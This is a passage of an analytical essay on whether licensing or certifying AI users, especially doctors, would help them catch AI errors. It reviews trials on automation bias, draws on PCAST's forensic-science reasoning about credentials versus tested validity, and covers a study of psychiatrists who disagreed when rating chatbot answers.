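Judging by these areas, the exam is for people who build systems with Claude. freeCodeCamp's *Claude Certified Architect Foundations Prep for Anthropic's New Certification Exam* describes a preparation course with a similar emphasis, including how to build an agent that gathers information, acts and verifies the results. A candidate writing for Udacity, an online education company, recalls questions about matching safeguards to how serious a mistake would be. For example, a system that can change a customer's account may need a person's approval before it acts, while one that summarises a document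 may not.

That knowledge is useful to the engineer who sets up a hospital's software, but the exam doesn't test whether a doctor reading the software's output can recognise a wrong diagnosis. The certificate is valid for only six months, according to the Udacity account, whereas the AI driver's licence is permanent.

### Objections to licensing users

Opponents of licensing fear that established companies and professions would shape the rules to keep out competitors. Radiologists, for instance, could press for a rule that only radiologists may use software that reads scans, even if trained nurses used it just as well. The AI driver's licence proposal addresses this by having one body write the requirements and other organisations issue the licences. But the issuers would then compete for candidates. According to the proposal, the cheapest and most convenient licences would be the most successful,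 so issuers would have a reason to set easy exams. Government auditors would have to retest a sample of licence holders to find out whether an issuer was too lenient.

Licensing would also keep some people from using AI. TIME's essay lists barriers to access and a less diverse group of users as drawbacks of the scheme it proposes. Supporters of the driver's licence reply that online courses are cheap and governments could pay for them, but a subsidy for course fees would not reduce the time spent on training. If each of a hospital's 1,000 employees needed five to twelve hours of training, the total would be 5,000 to 12,000 working hours, or roughly three to seven years of one person's full-time work. This may be reasonable for staff who act on drug doses, but it is hard to justify for those who use a chatbot to write appointment letters. In a clinic without a specialist, a strict rule might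 also leave patients without the software.

A syllabus can also go out of date. Someone who qualified when GPT-4o was new might have studied chatbots that answer questions, and a permanent single-class licence would now let that person run agents that act on their own. Renewal would help, but it takes more time. A twelve-hour course takes 24 hours a year if repeated every six months, compared with 2.4 hours a year if repeated every five years, the interval for Switzerland's firearm licence. Some content ages slowly, such as the habits of keeping the prompt and opening every cited source, but knowledge of a particular model's typical mistakes may be out of date after the next update. A permanent licence is therefore easier to defend for general habits than for skill with a particular model.

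Enforcement may be the hardest problem, because people without a licence could use a foreign service, borrow a colleague's account or run an open model on their own computer. The driver's licence proposal acknowledges the risk from foreign services and concludes that countries would have to cooperate. Enforcement would be much easier in hospitals and banks, which control their own software and already answer to regulators. But regulators could make these organisations responsible for choosing competent staff, as Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act does, without licensing the whole population.

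TIME's essay replies to its critics that, without a well-designed system of qualifications, society would have to rely entirely on regulating how engineers build AI. That overlooks rules about how people use AI that don't depend on a licence. SR 11-7 required banks to have independent reviewers challenge their models, and Florida requires people to verify their citations.

### A rating for one system

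To fly a large airliner, a pilot needs both a licence and a *type rating*, a qualification for that type of aircraft. Candidates learn the aircraft's systems and practise emergencies in a simulator before an examiner tests them. An equivalent for AI would qualify a radiologist to use one version of one product for one purpose. TIME's essay suggests something close to this, that AI companies could support training programmes for their individual systems.

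Unlike a general licence, such a rating could test the skill that the job requires. For example, a hospital could give a radiologist 100 old scans along with the software's diagnoses, 20 of which are known to be wrong. If she rejects 18 of those 20, her catch rate on the test is 90%. The examiner would also have to count how many of the 80 correct diagnoses she rejects, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors. With only 20 errors in the test, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

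The comparison with aircraft does not hold when the software changes. Airlines know which aircraft they are flying, and pilots get extra training when they move to a different variant. Hosted AI models can change without notice, and a radiologist who has learned to look for one version's mistakes may miss those of the next. A hospital could insist on a fixed version and retest its staff before each update, but a doctor who used eight AI products that each changed four times a year would face 32 tests a year.

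The developer could run the test, since it knows its system best, but it has a commercial reason to make the rating easy and to say little about the system's failures. A hospital or professional body would be more independent but would need its own collection of cases with known answers. No such collection can exist for predictions about refused borrowers, so a type rating would work best for scan readings and other outputs that someone can later check.

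Some proposals would examine and license clinical AI itself rather than its user. In 2025 Eric Bressman and three co-authors suggested treating it much like a doctor, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A system would pass "national board examinations", complete a supervised "residency" in accredited health centres, and receive permission for specified functions and patients. It would take updated tests every year, and a board could suspend its licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model law that would instead license companies to provide care through AI, including without human supervision of each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a company would first receive a provisional two-year licence, and would get it automatically, on its own sworn statement, if the state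 failed to decide within 90 days. Two weeks after the Institute posted its latest version, the American Medical Association published its own framework, in which "licensure" means permission for an AI system to perform a defined clinical function, not a licence to practise medicine. The Association wants that permission to depend on evidence and continued good performance, whereas the model law's 90-day rule could let a company start treating patients before the state had judged its evidence.

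## Do trained users catch the errors of AI?

Proposals to license or certify AI users assume that a trained person will reject more wrong outputs than an untrained one. In most of the relevant experiments, doctors diagnose patients from short written cases with the help of an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Few show whether training makes a difference, because the researchers usually trained every participant.

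### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the bias attracted researchers' attention first in aviation and later in medicine. It leads to two kinds of error, which *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls commission and omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission when she accepts a false alarm from her software, and an error of omission when she overlooks a tumour because the software didn't mark it.

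People made errors of commission, in which they follow incorrect automated advice, before chatbots existed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of machine-interpreted electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary drugs in 10%.

Training users to catch the AI's omissions is harder, because a user who questions every suggestion may still not look where the software made none. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

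### Three trials in Pakistan

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues have run three randomised trials with doctors already trained to use language models.

The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, randomly assigned 60 doctors to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4o. They had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Experts scored their possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed. Of the 58 doctors who finished, those with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2).

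GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. According to LUMS, doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seems to have missed. Trained doctors can therefore improve on the model's answers, but on average they would have scored higher by copying them, provided their own prompts produced answers as good as the researchers' prompts did.

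The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations on six cases. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

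The doctors who were offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The third trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether two cues could help doctors recognise bad advice. The 72 trained doctors were offered recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and the other rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, using the average of scores from three language models of different families. Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9).

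That is encouraging, but the planted errors may have made the rating look better than it would in a hospital. ChatGPT did not make these mistakes itself, so there was no particular reason for other models to make them too. But different models often make the same mistakes on their own, and the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis. We also can't tell from the overall score whether the cues helped doctors reject wrong advice, accept right advice, or both.

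### What the training added

None of the three trials randomised the training. Every doctor in the first two had already taken the course, and the third admitted only doctors with at least 10 hours of structured training, according to its entry on DecenTrialz, a site that lists clinical trials. The first trial therefore measures the effect of access to the model, the second the effect of flawed advice, and the third the effect of the cues. The results would fit training that helped a great deal, did nothing or made the doctors too trusting. The first trial's abstract nevertheless concludes that its findings underscore "the critical need for AI education".

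A much larger study of a course has a similar gap. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues) tested 326 doctors from 39 countries before and after a 1.5-hour online course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the share who reached the 80% pass mark rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the doctors could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the whole improvement could have come from the model rather than the course.

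Qunaibi and colleagues say that a control group without the course was impractical because the course was the participants' main reason for taking part. They could have given everyone GPT-4 for the second test and randomly chosen half to take that test before the course instead of after it. That half would have served as the control group and still received the course. The participants were also unusually motivated, since only about a fifth of the eligible doctors who signed up finished both tests.

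In a US trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors no such training and randomly assigned them to use either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. GPT-4 made little or no difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone scored 92%.

| | Goh and colleagues | First trial in Pakistan |
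|---|---|---|
| **Doctors** | 50 in the US | 58 in Pakistan |
| **AI training from the researchers** | None | Everyone |
| **Model** | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| **Time for up to six cases** | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| **Score without the model** | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| **Score with the model** | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| **Adjusted difference** | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |

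Training may not explain the whole 25.5-point difference between the two gains (27.5 and 2 points), because the doctors, the model and the time limit also differed. The doctors' starting scores matter most, since the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve. The US doctors already scored 74% without the model, so a gain of 27.5 points would have taken them above 100%.

In the US trial, GPT-4's estimated benefit was 5 points for doctors who already used it more than once a month and −0.5 points for the rest. Both intervals are wide and include zero. Even a clear difference would not show that practice had helped, because doctors who choose to use a chatbot regularly may differ from the rest in other ways.

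### Bad information or automation bias?

The result of the second Pakistani trial may reflect bad information rather than automation bias. The trial compared doctors given good AI advice with doctors given partly flawed AI advice. It had no group without AI, so it can't show how the doctors would have done on their own.

Suppose doctors score 60% without help and 85% with good advice, and always ignore bad advice. Over six cases, they average 85% if all the advice is good and 72.5% if the advice is bad in three cases, because they score 60% on those three. These averages are very close to the trial's 84.9% and 73.3%, yet the doctors in the example never accepted a wrong suggestion. They did worse only because they had good advice on fewer cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the size of the gap can't show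 whether doctors accepted bad advice or just had less good advice.

The trial still shows that 20 hours of training didn't enable doctors to make up for flawed advice. But finding out whether they deferred to that advice requires a comparison with people who have none.

Experiments that included a group without AI have found that people do worse with wrong advice than they would alone. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion chose wrongly more often than people who saw none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals with a similar result. The British breast-screening readers also did worse with the AI than without it on the cancers it missed. The second trial is weaker evidence of automation bias because it had no group without AI, but this gives little reason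 to doubt that the bias exists.

The bias may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors were given the same wrong advice, presented as the work of either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This does not make deferring to AI any less harmful to patients, but if the problem is deference to advice in general, teaching doctors how language models work may do little to fix it.

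### Does experience help?

The best-known experiment on the effect of experience is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers gave them suggested ratings for each scan, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had in fact chosen the ratings themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

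| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the software was right would have missed nearly all of this difference.

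This study also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of each fall in accuracy could come from losing useful help. But that would explain the whole fall among inexperienced radiologists only if they would rate just one in five of those mammograms correctly without help, which seems unlikely. The size of the effect in ordinary screening is unknown. Software in clinical use makes far fewer errors than 12 in 40, which could make radiologists more trusting. Radiologists in the study were also not responsible for real patients, which could have made them less careful.

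Smaller studies also suggest that experience helps. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw a wrong AI label made the wrong decision 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that those further along in training were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but it recommends larger studies to confirm this.

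These studies compared people by their knowledge of the field and didn't measure knowledge of AI use, which an "AI driver's licence" would test. A radiologist with 20 years of experience can reject a wrong rating because she knows what a tumour looks like, even if she has never studied AI. The studies also didn't assign experience at random, so experienced radiologists may differ from beginners in other ways, for instance because weaker radiologists have left the profession.

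When users see the AI's output may also matter. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both lay people and doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Without training anyone, a hospital could hide the software's output until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. This would take longer, and the doctor could still change a correct diagnosis after seeing the output.

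### Trials that did randomise training

A few trials outside medicine have assigned training at random. Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, divided 164 law students into three groups for an exam on spotting legal issues. One group had no AI, one could use a language model, and one could use it after about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students who had access to the model (p = 0.027).

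This is evidence that a short course can improve results, but it doesn't show that trained students caught more of the model's errors. The higher grades could reflect more use of the model, better prompts or more careful checking. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), an earlier legal trial, didn't test the effect of training because it randomised only access to GPT-4. All 60 students had training first, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*.

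The most relevant experiment tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave some of them GPT-4, gave others GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts, and had the rest work without AI. They designed one task, a business case, so that GPT-4 would tend to mislead its users. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 84.5% of the consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the overview.

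Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow the AI. Because the experiment included a group without AI, it shows that the AI's advice did harm rather than merely failing to help. The extra harm from the overview is less certain. If half of the consultants did this task, in three equal groups, the 95% interval for the 10.6-point gap would run from about −1 to 22 points, so chance could explain it. The training was also about prompts, and a course on finding errors might have had the opposite effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that training in AI necessarily makes people more careful.

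Self-assessment is a poor substitute for testing whether trained users catch errors. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 141 people who had taken part in an AI-literacy exercise rated their own literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 among 133 who had not. These ratings don't show whether the people who did the exercise would reject more wrong outputs.

### A trial that would settle the question

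A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors to a course on checking AI output or to an equally long course on something else. Each doctor would then diagnose some cases without AI, some with right advice and some with wrong advice, without knowing which advice was wrong. The researchers would also vary which cases came with which advice, so that differences in difficulty cancelled out.

The results for right advice matter as much as those for wrong advice. Suppose the doctors reached the following shares of correct diagnoses:

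| | Without AI | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other course | 60% | 85% | 45% |
| AI course, if it teaches doctors to tell right advice from wrong | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| AI course, if it only makes them more suspicious | 60% | 75% | 55% |

Either kind of AI course would reduce the harm from wrong advice by 10 points. But if the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the doctors would be right 83.0% of the time after the other course, 83.5% after the first kind of AI course and 74.0% after the second. Doctors made suspicious by the second kind would reject more wrong advice than those who took the other course, but still misdiagnose more patients. If half of the advice were wrong, as in the second and third Pakistani trials, both groups would be right 65% of the time, and the results would not show the harm done by suspicion.

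Such a trial would have to be larger than the existing ones. It would need about 390 diagnoses with wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. If each doctor made three of these diagnoses, that would take 130 doctors per group, or 260 in all. The trial would actually need somewhat more, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

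The wrong advice should come from real mistakes by current models, since planted errors may be easier or harder to notice. The researchers should also retest the doctors some months later and after the model has changed, because a licence would have to stay useful for that long.

A realistic error rate is the most time-consuming requirement. If only 5% of the advice is wrong, a doctor has to work through about 60 AI-assisted cases to see three errors. In the first Pakistani trial, doctors with GPT-4o took about ten minutes per case, so 60 cases would take about ten hours. It would be quicker to start with tasks that take a minute or two, such as reading single scans with known biopsy results.

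## Why does a credential not show that an output is valid?

Suppose a hospital lets only certified doctors use its diagnostic software, and one of them accepts the software's diagnosis of a patient. The certificate is evidence about the doctor. Whether the diagnosis is right depends on the patient's illness and on the method that produced the diagnosis. Anyone who treats the certificate as a reason to believe the diagnosis relies on an argument with three steps:

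1. The doctor passed the exam.
2. Doctors who pass the exam reject most of the software's wrong diagnoses and accept most of its right ones.
3. A diagnosis that this doctor has accepted is therefore probably right.

The certificate proves only the first step. Establishing the second requires giving certified doctors a set of diagnoses whose right answers are known and counting their mistakes. The certificate would be good evidence if the exam did that. If the exam instead asked about ethics, data protection and how language models work, the second step is a guess, and trials with trained doctors haven't yet measured it.

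### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and mistakenly rejects 5% of the right ones, which leaves 855 right outputs. The error rate among the outputs she accepts then depends on her catch rate:

| Catch rate | Wrong outputs accepted | All outputs accepted | Error rate among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% |
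| 60% | 40 | 895 | 4.5% |
| 25% | 75 | 930 | 8.1% |
| 5% | 95 | 950 | 10% |

With a catch rate of 5%, she rejects wrong outputs no more often than right ones, so the error rate is the same as with no review. The hospital could have saved her salary and thrown away every twentieth output at random. In general, if e is the error rate before review, c the catch rate and r the share of right outputs that she rejects:

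error rate after review = e(1 − c) ÷ [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Review lowers the error rate only if c is larger than r. In this example, she would have to catch more than 91% of the wrong outputs to bring the error rate below 1%.

Requiring a certificate improves the accepted outputs only to the extent that the certificate predicts c and r. If certified staff catch 60% of wrong outputs and other staff catch 25%, letting only certified staff review outputs cuts the error rate among accepted outputs from 8.1% to 4.5%. If certified staff catch 27%, the same rule cuts it only to 7.9%, however hard the exam was.

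People with the same credential can also have very different catch rates. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists caught far fewer wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 listed five possibilities than when it gave one with step-by-step reasoning. A catch rate therefore applies to a person reviewing a particular system's output in a particular format, and no one can tell from a radiology licence which format the hospital will use.

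### The lesson from forensic science

PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) makes the argument most fully. It concerns methods for judging whether two samples, such as fingerprints or bullets, come from the same source. The people who used these methods had professional societies, certificates, accredited laboratories, codes of ethics and long experience. PCAST concluded that none of this can substitute for evidence that a method gives right answers. PCAST's slides, *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts*, explain that this is "because they don't actually test the method". Pseudosciences can have similar credentials. For example, an association of astrologers could set a difficult exam, publish a journal and expel members for misconduct without making their horoscopes more accurate.

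Experience doesn't show that an output is valid either, because in real cases nobody tells the examiner the right answer, so she can't count her mistakes or learn from them. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The unit had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST points out that the witness had assumed every mistake had been discovered.

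Of PCAST's two levels of validity, a certificate may help to show validity as applied, which depends partly on the examiner's skill, but not foundational validity, which depends on the method. Bite-mark analysis, for example, gives unreliable answers even when the examiner follows every step perfectly.

#### Black-box studies

Fingerprint comparison is what PCAST calls a subjective method, because examiners use their own judgement to choose which features to compare and to decide when two prints are similar enough. Nobody can inspect that judgement directly, so PCAST treats it as a black box and asks for studies of what comes out:

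1. Researchers collect pairs of samples whose true sources they know, of the same quality as those in real cases.
2. They fix the procedure and the analysis in advance.
3. Many examiners judge many pairs, and neither they nor anyone they deal with knows the answers.
4. The researchers count the false matches and the missed ones.

PCAST also wants people with no stake in the result to run or oversee these studies. It wants the data to be open and at least two studies by separate groups. It leaves out inconclusive answers when it calculates the rate of false matches, because prosecutors rarely use them against a defendant. Suppose a method gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. Counting the inconclusive answers would give a misleading error rate of 1%, because every definite answer was wrong.

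Examiners had used fingerprints for about a century before anyone ran such a study. By 2016 PCAST found only two that had the right design:

| Study | False matches among definite answers | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade police, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without 35 apparent clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% | 1 in 73 |

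PCAST considers the last row improper, since researchers shouldn't discard errors after seeing the results, and a clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction. Even the FBI's rate is thousands of times higher than most people would guess. Mock jurors in an online experiment that PCAST cites put the chance of a false fingerprint match at 1 in 5.5 million.

Fingerprint comparison and bite-mark analysis both had trained and experienced practitioners, and only tests distinguished the two methods. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, with error rates that juries should hear about, and rejected bite-mark analysis.

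A later study supports the FBI's lower figure. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons*, tested 156 practising examiners on pairs of prints from searches of the FBI's current database. On pairs from different people, 0.2% of all responses were false matches. Leaving out the inconclusive and unusable prints, as PCAST does, raises this to about 0.3%. The examiners wrongly excluded 4.2% of the pairs from the same finger.

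One examiner made most of the false matches. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, report 11,394 responses on pairs of prints from different people, so a rate of 0.2% is about 23 false matches. This examiner made more than half of them, or at least 12, on about 80 such pairs. That is an error rate of around 15% or more, compared with about 0.1% for everyone else. All 156 examiners did the same job, and a defendant who knew only that a practising examiner had matched his print could not tell whether that examiner had the high error rate or the low one.

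### Qualifications and methods in court

US law makes a similar distinction. Rule 702 lists the witness's expertise separately from the data, the method and its application. In the Supreme Court case *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer claimed that PCBs, chemicals that had contaminated the fluid in his employer's transformers, had promoted his disease. His experts relied on studies of infant mice that developed a different kind of cancer after researchers injected them with huge doses of PCBs. The experts also cited four studies of people. In one, the researchers found no grounds for linking the deaths they studied to PCBs, and another didn't mention PCBs.

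The trial judge excluded the experts' opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that courts need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only by the expert's own word. A court may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The Court objected that the experts' studies did not support what they said about this patient. It did not find that the experts were incompetent or that PCBs are harmless.

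*Joiner* does not discuss qualifications, but a 1999 Supreme Court case about a failed tyre separates them from the expert's method. The trial judge did not question the expert's qualifications but excluded his testimony because his method could not reliably show why the tyre had failed. The Supreme Court agreed and said the issue was whether he could determine why that particular tyre had failed, not whether his general approach was sound.

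A professional can also vouch for an AI output without evidence that applies to the case. Suppose a licensed doctor says that a patient's risk score is right because the software did well in a published study. If that study covered adults in city hospitals and the patient is a child in a rural clinic, the doctor's licence doesn't show that the study's results apply to the child.

### When experience deserves trust

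PCAST limits its claim to methods of measurement. It accepts that experience may qualify a surgeon to judge whether another surgeon acted appropriately, or a psychiatrist to judge whether a defendant can assist in his own defence. Much of the review of AI output is more like these examples than like matching fingerprints, so the argument needs an explanation of when experience produces good judgement.

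The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed in a 2009 paper on two conditions for doing so. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. An anaesthetist meets both because the body responds to drugs in fairly regular ways and she sees the patient's blood pressure change within minutes of adjusting a dose.

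Reviewers can't learn from feedback when nobody can check the outputs. A loan officer who approves a model's rejections never learns which of the rejected applicants would have repaid. After 20 years he may be fast, consistent and sure of himself without having become any more accurate. An update may also change the kinds of mistake the model makes, so his experience with earlier versions can become unreliable.

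#### Three psychiatrists

Mental health is a difficult field on both counts, and one study had certified specialists judge AI output in it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 write 360 answers to invented messages from people in distress. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their standards. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

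The researchers used the intraclass correlation to measure agreement among the psychiatrists. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and on the scale they used, anything below 0.40 is poor. The eight values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Pooling all the scores gave 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from disagreement between the psychiatrists and from measurement error.

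These figures partly reflect how similar the answers were. If all 360 had been equally good, the correlation would have been near zero even if the psychiatrists had differed only slightly, because there would have been no real differences to detect. Their scores were typically about half a point from the average for an answer, a smaller disagreement than 0.269 suggests. But the disagreement over how clearly each answer stated the limits of what an AI can do was far too large to explain this way. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while psychiatrist A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, A would have passed every answer and C would have failed at least 92% of them.

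Interviews with the psychiatrists explained the difference. C gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies rather than making mistakes. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each philosophy is, but their disagreement shows that certification didn't settle which standard to apply. A company that wanted its chatbot approved could hire A and truthfully say that a certified psychiatrist had reviewed it.

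Disagreement was also high where mistakes could be most serious. Scores for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were on average 0.60 points from the mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about ADHD. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm were the most disputed categories, although in the paper's figures, answers that might reinforce hallucinations were slightly more disputed than those about suicide. Feedback is also scarce here, since someone who rates a single reply never learns what the user did next. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians' predictions of suicide were only slightly better than chance.

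Averaging more ratings would make the scores more stable. The average of the three psychiatrists' scores has a reliability of 0.525, by the standard formula:

reliability of an average of k raters = k × 0.269 ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × 0.269]

If further psychiatrists disagreed to the same extent, it would take nine to pass 0.75, which counts as excellent on the scale. Jafari and colleagues object that averaging incompatible standards may produce a standard that no psychiatrist holds. Agreement would not prove validity in any case, because nine psychiatrists could all like an answer that does not help people. Caban warns that raters who agree perfectly about a distorted test are only agreeing on the distortion.

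### What the critics say

Prosecutors and forensic scientists objected to PCAST's report. The NDAA, an association of US prosecutors, told President Obama it had "substantial concern" about the report's logic (NDAA, 2016). The Justice Department said the report had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. In its reply to critics, PCAST (2017) says it asked the department for those studies and the department eventually had none to add. PCAST was judging objections to its own work, but anyone who knew of a suitable study could have published the reference.

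Many forensic organisations argued that a method can be valid without this kind of test, since certification, accreditation, training and manuals of best practice also support its validity. PCAST agrees that these "play a critical role in any professional discipline" but says that none of them can establish validity, and that none of the critics proposed another way to establish it for a subjective method. A committee of hair examiners conceded that nobody knew the error rate of their comparisons but denied that this made the field less scientific. PCAST replied that the missing error rate was the central issue, which is hard to dispute when a court wants to know how much weight a match deserves.

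A committee of fingerprint specialists offered a better argument, that doctors often treat patients on the basis of experience, without established evidence, and people don't call medicine invalid. PCAST answered that a doctor acts for the patient's benefit and with the patient's consent, and that the law requires expert testimony, but not medical treatment, to rest on "reliable principles and methods". These differences explain why society tolerates a doctor's hunches, but they don't make the hunches accurate. They also give little support to a bank that relies on an AI output to refuse a loan, because the applicant hasn't agreed to bear the risk of a mistake.

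The specialists also worried that demanding black-box studies would take money from research into objective methods. PCAST largely agreed about fingerprints, whose validity such studies had already established. For an untested method, PCAST wants either a test or a new objective method to replace it.

#### Does a second examiner solve the problem?

Accredited laboratories have a second examiner check the first one's work. The Justice Department argued that the FBI Laboratory's verification procedures would have revealed an error rate as high as Miami-Dade's, and that the two examiners' error rates should be multiplied. On that reasoning, two examiners who each make 1 false match in 24 comparisons would both make the same one only once in 576. PCAST objected that a difficult print may mislead both examiners. The same problem arises when one language model checks another.

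For fingerprints, the evidence partly supports the laboratories. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners looked at 15 of the 42 false matches and repeated none, though with so few cases the true repeat rate could be as high as 18%. Hicklin and colleagues also found that no two examiners made the same false match, even though an average of about 47 examiners judged each pair. Second examiners were less useful for catching missed matches, because 15% of these errors recurred.

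These results come from examiners who worked separately. In many laboratories the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, which can influence her. PCAST describes a small experiment in which five examiners re-examined prints they had declared a match five years earlier. The researchers led them to believe that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity, and four of the five no longer saw a match. An accreditation body could therefore do real good by requiring second examiners to work without knowing the first conclusion. The benefit would come from the procedure, and someone would still have to measure its size.

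#### What credentials do provide

A credential can show a minimum level of skill. In an Australian study that PCAST describes, 37 experts and 37 novices made the same fingerprint comparisons, and the experts did much better. A hospital with no test results for its applicants would therefore be sensible to prefer a trained radiologist to someone with no training. But this evidence is about expertise in reading prints or scans, and a hospital can't assume that a course in AI has the same effect.

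Credentials also make it clear who is responsible. A licensing board can question a doctor who accepted a wrong diagnosis, suspend her or end her career, and this threat gives her a reason to open the patient's file, check the quoted blood results and keep a record. But it can't help her recognise an error that leaves no sign she could have noticed. The threat is also weaker when errors are never discovered, because a board can punish only the mistakes it hears about.

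### A certificate that would be evidence

A certificate would meet this objection if it reported how often the holder catches invalid outputs and how often she rejects valid ones, with margins of error, as a well-designed rating for one system does. PCAST's conditions for testing forensic examiners would make such a rating stronger evidence. The test cases should cover the full range of difficulty that the holder will meet at work, and testing should continue after she qualifies. The body that sets the test should also gain nothing from a high pass rate. PCAST quotes the head of a leading US testing company as saying that "Easy tests are favored by the community."

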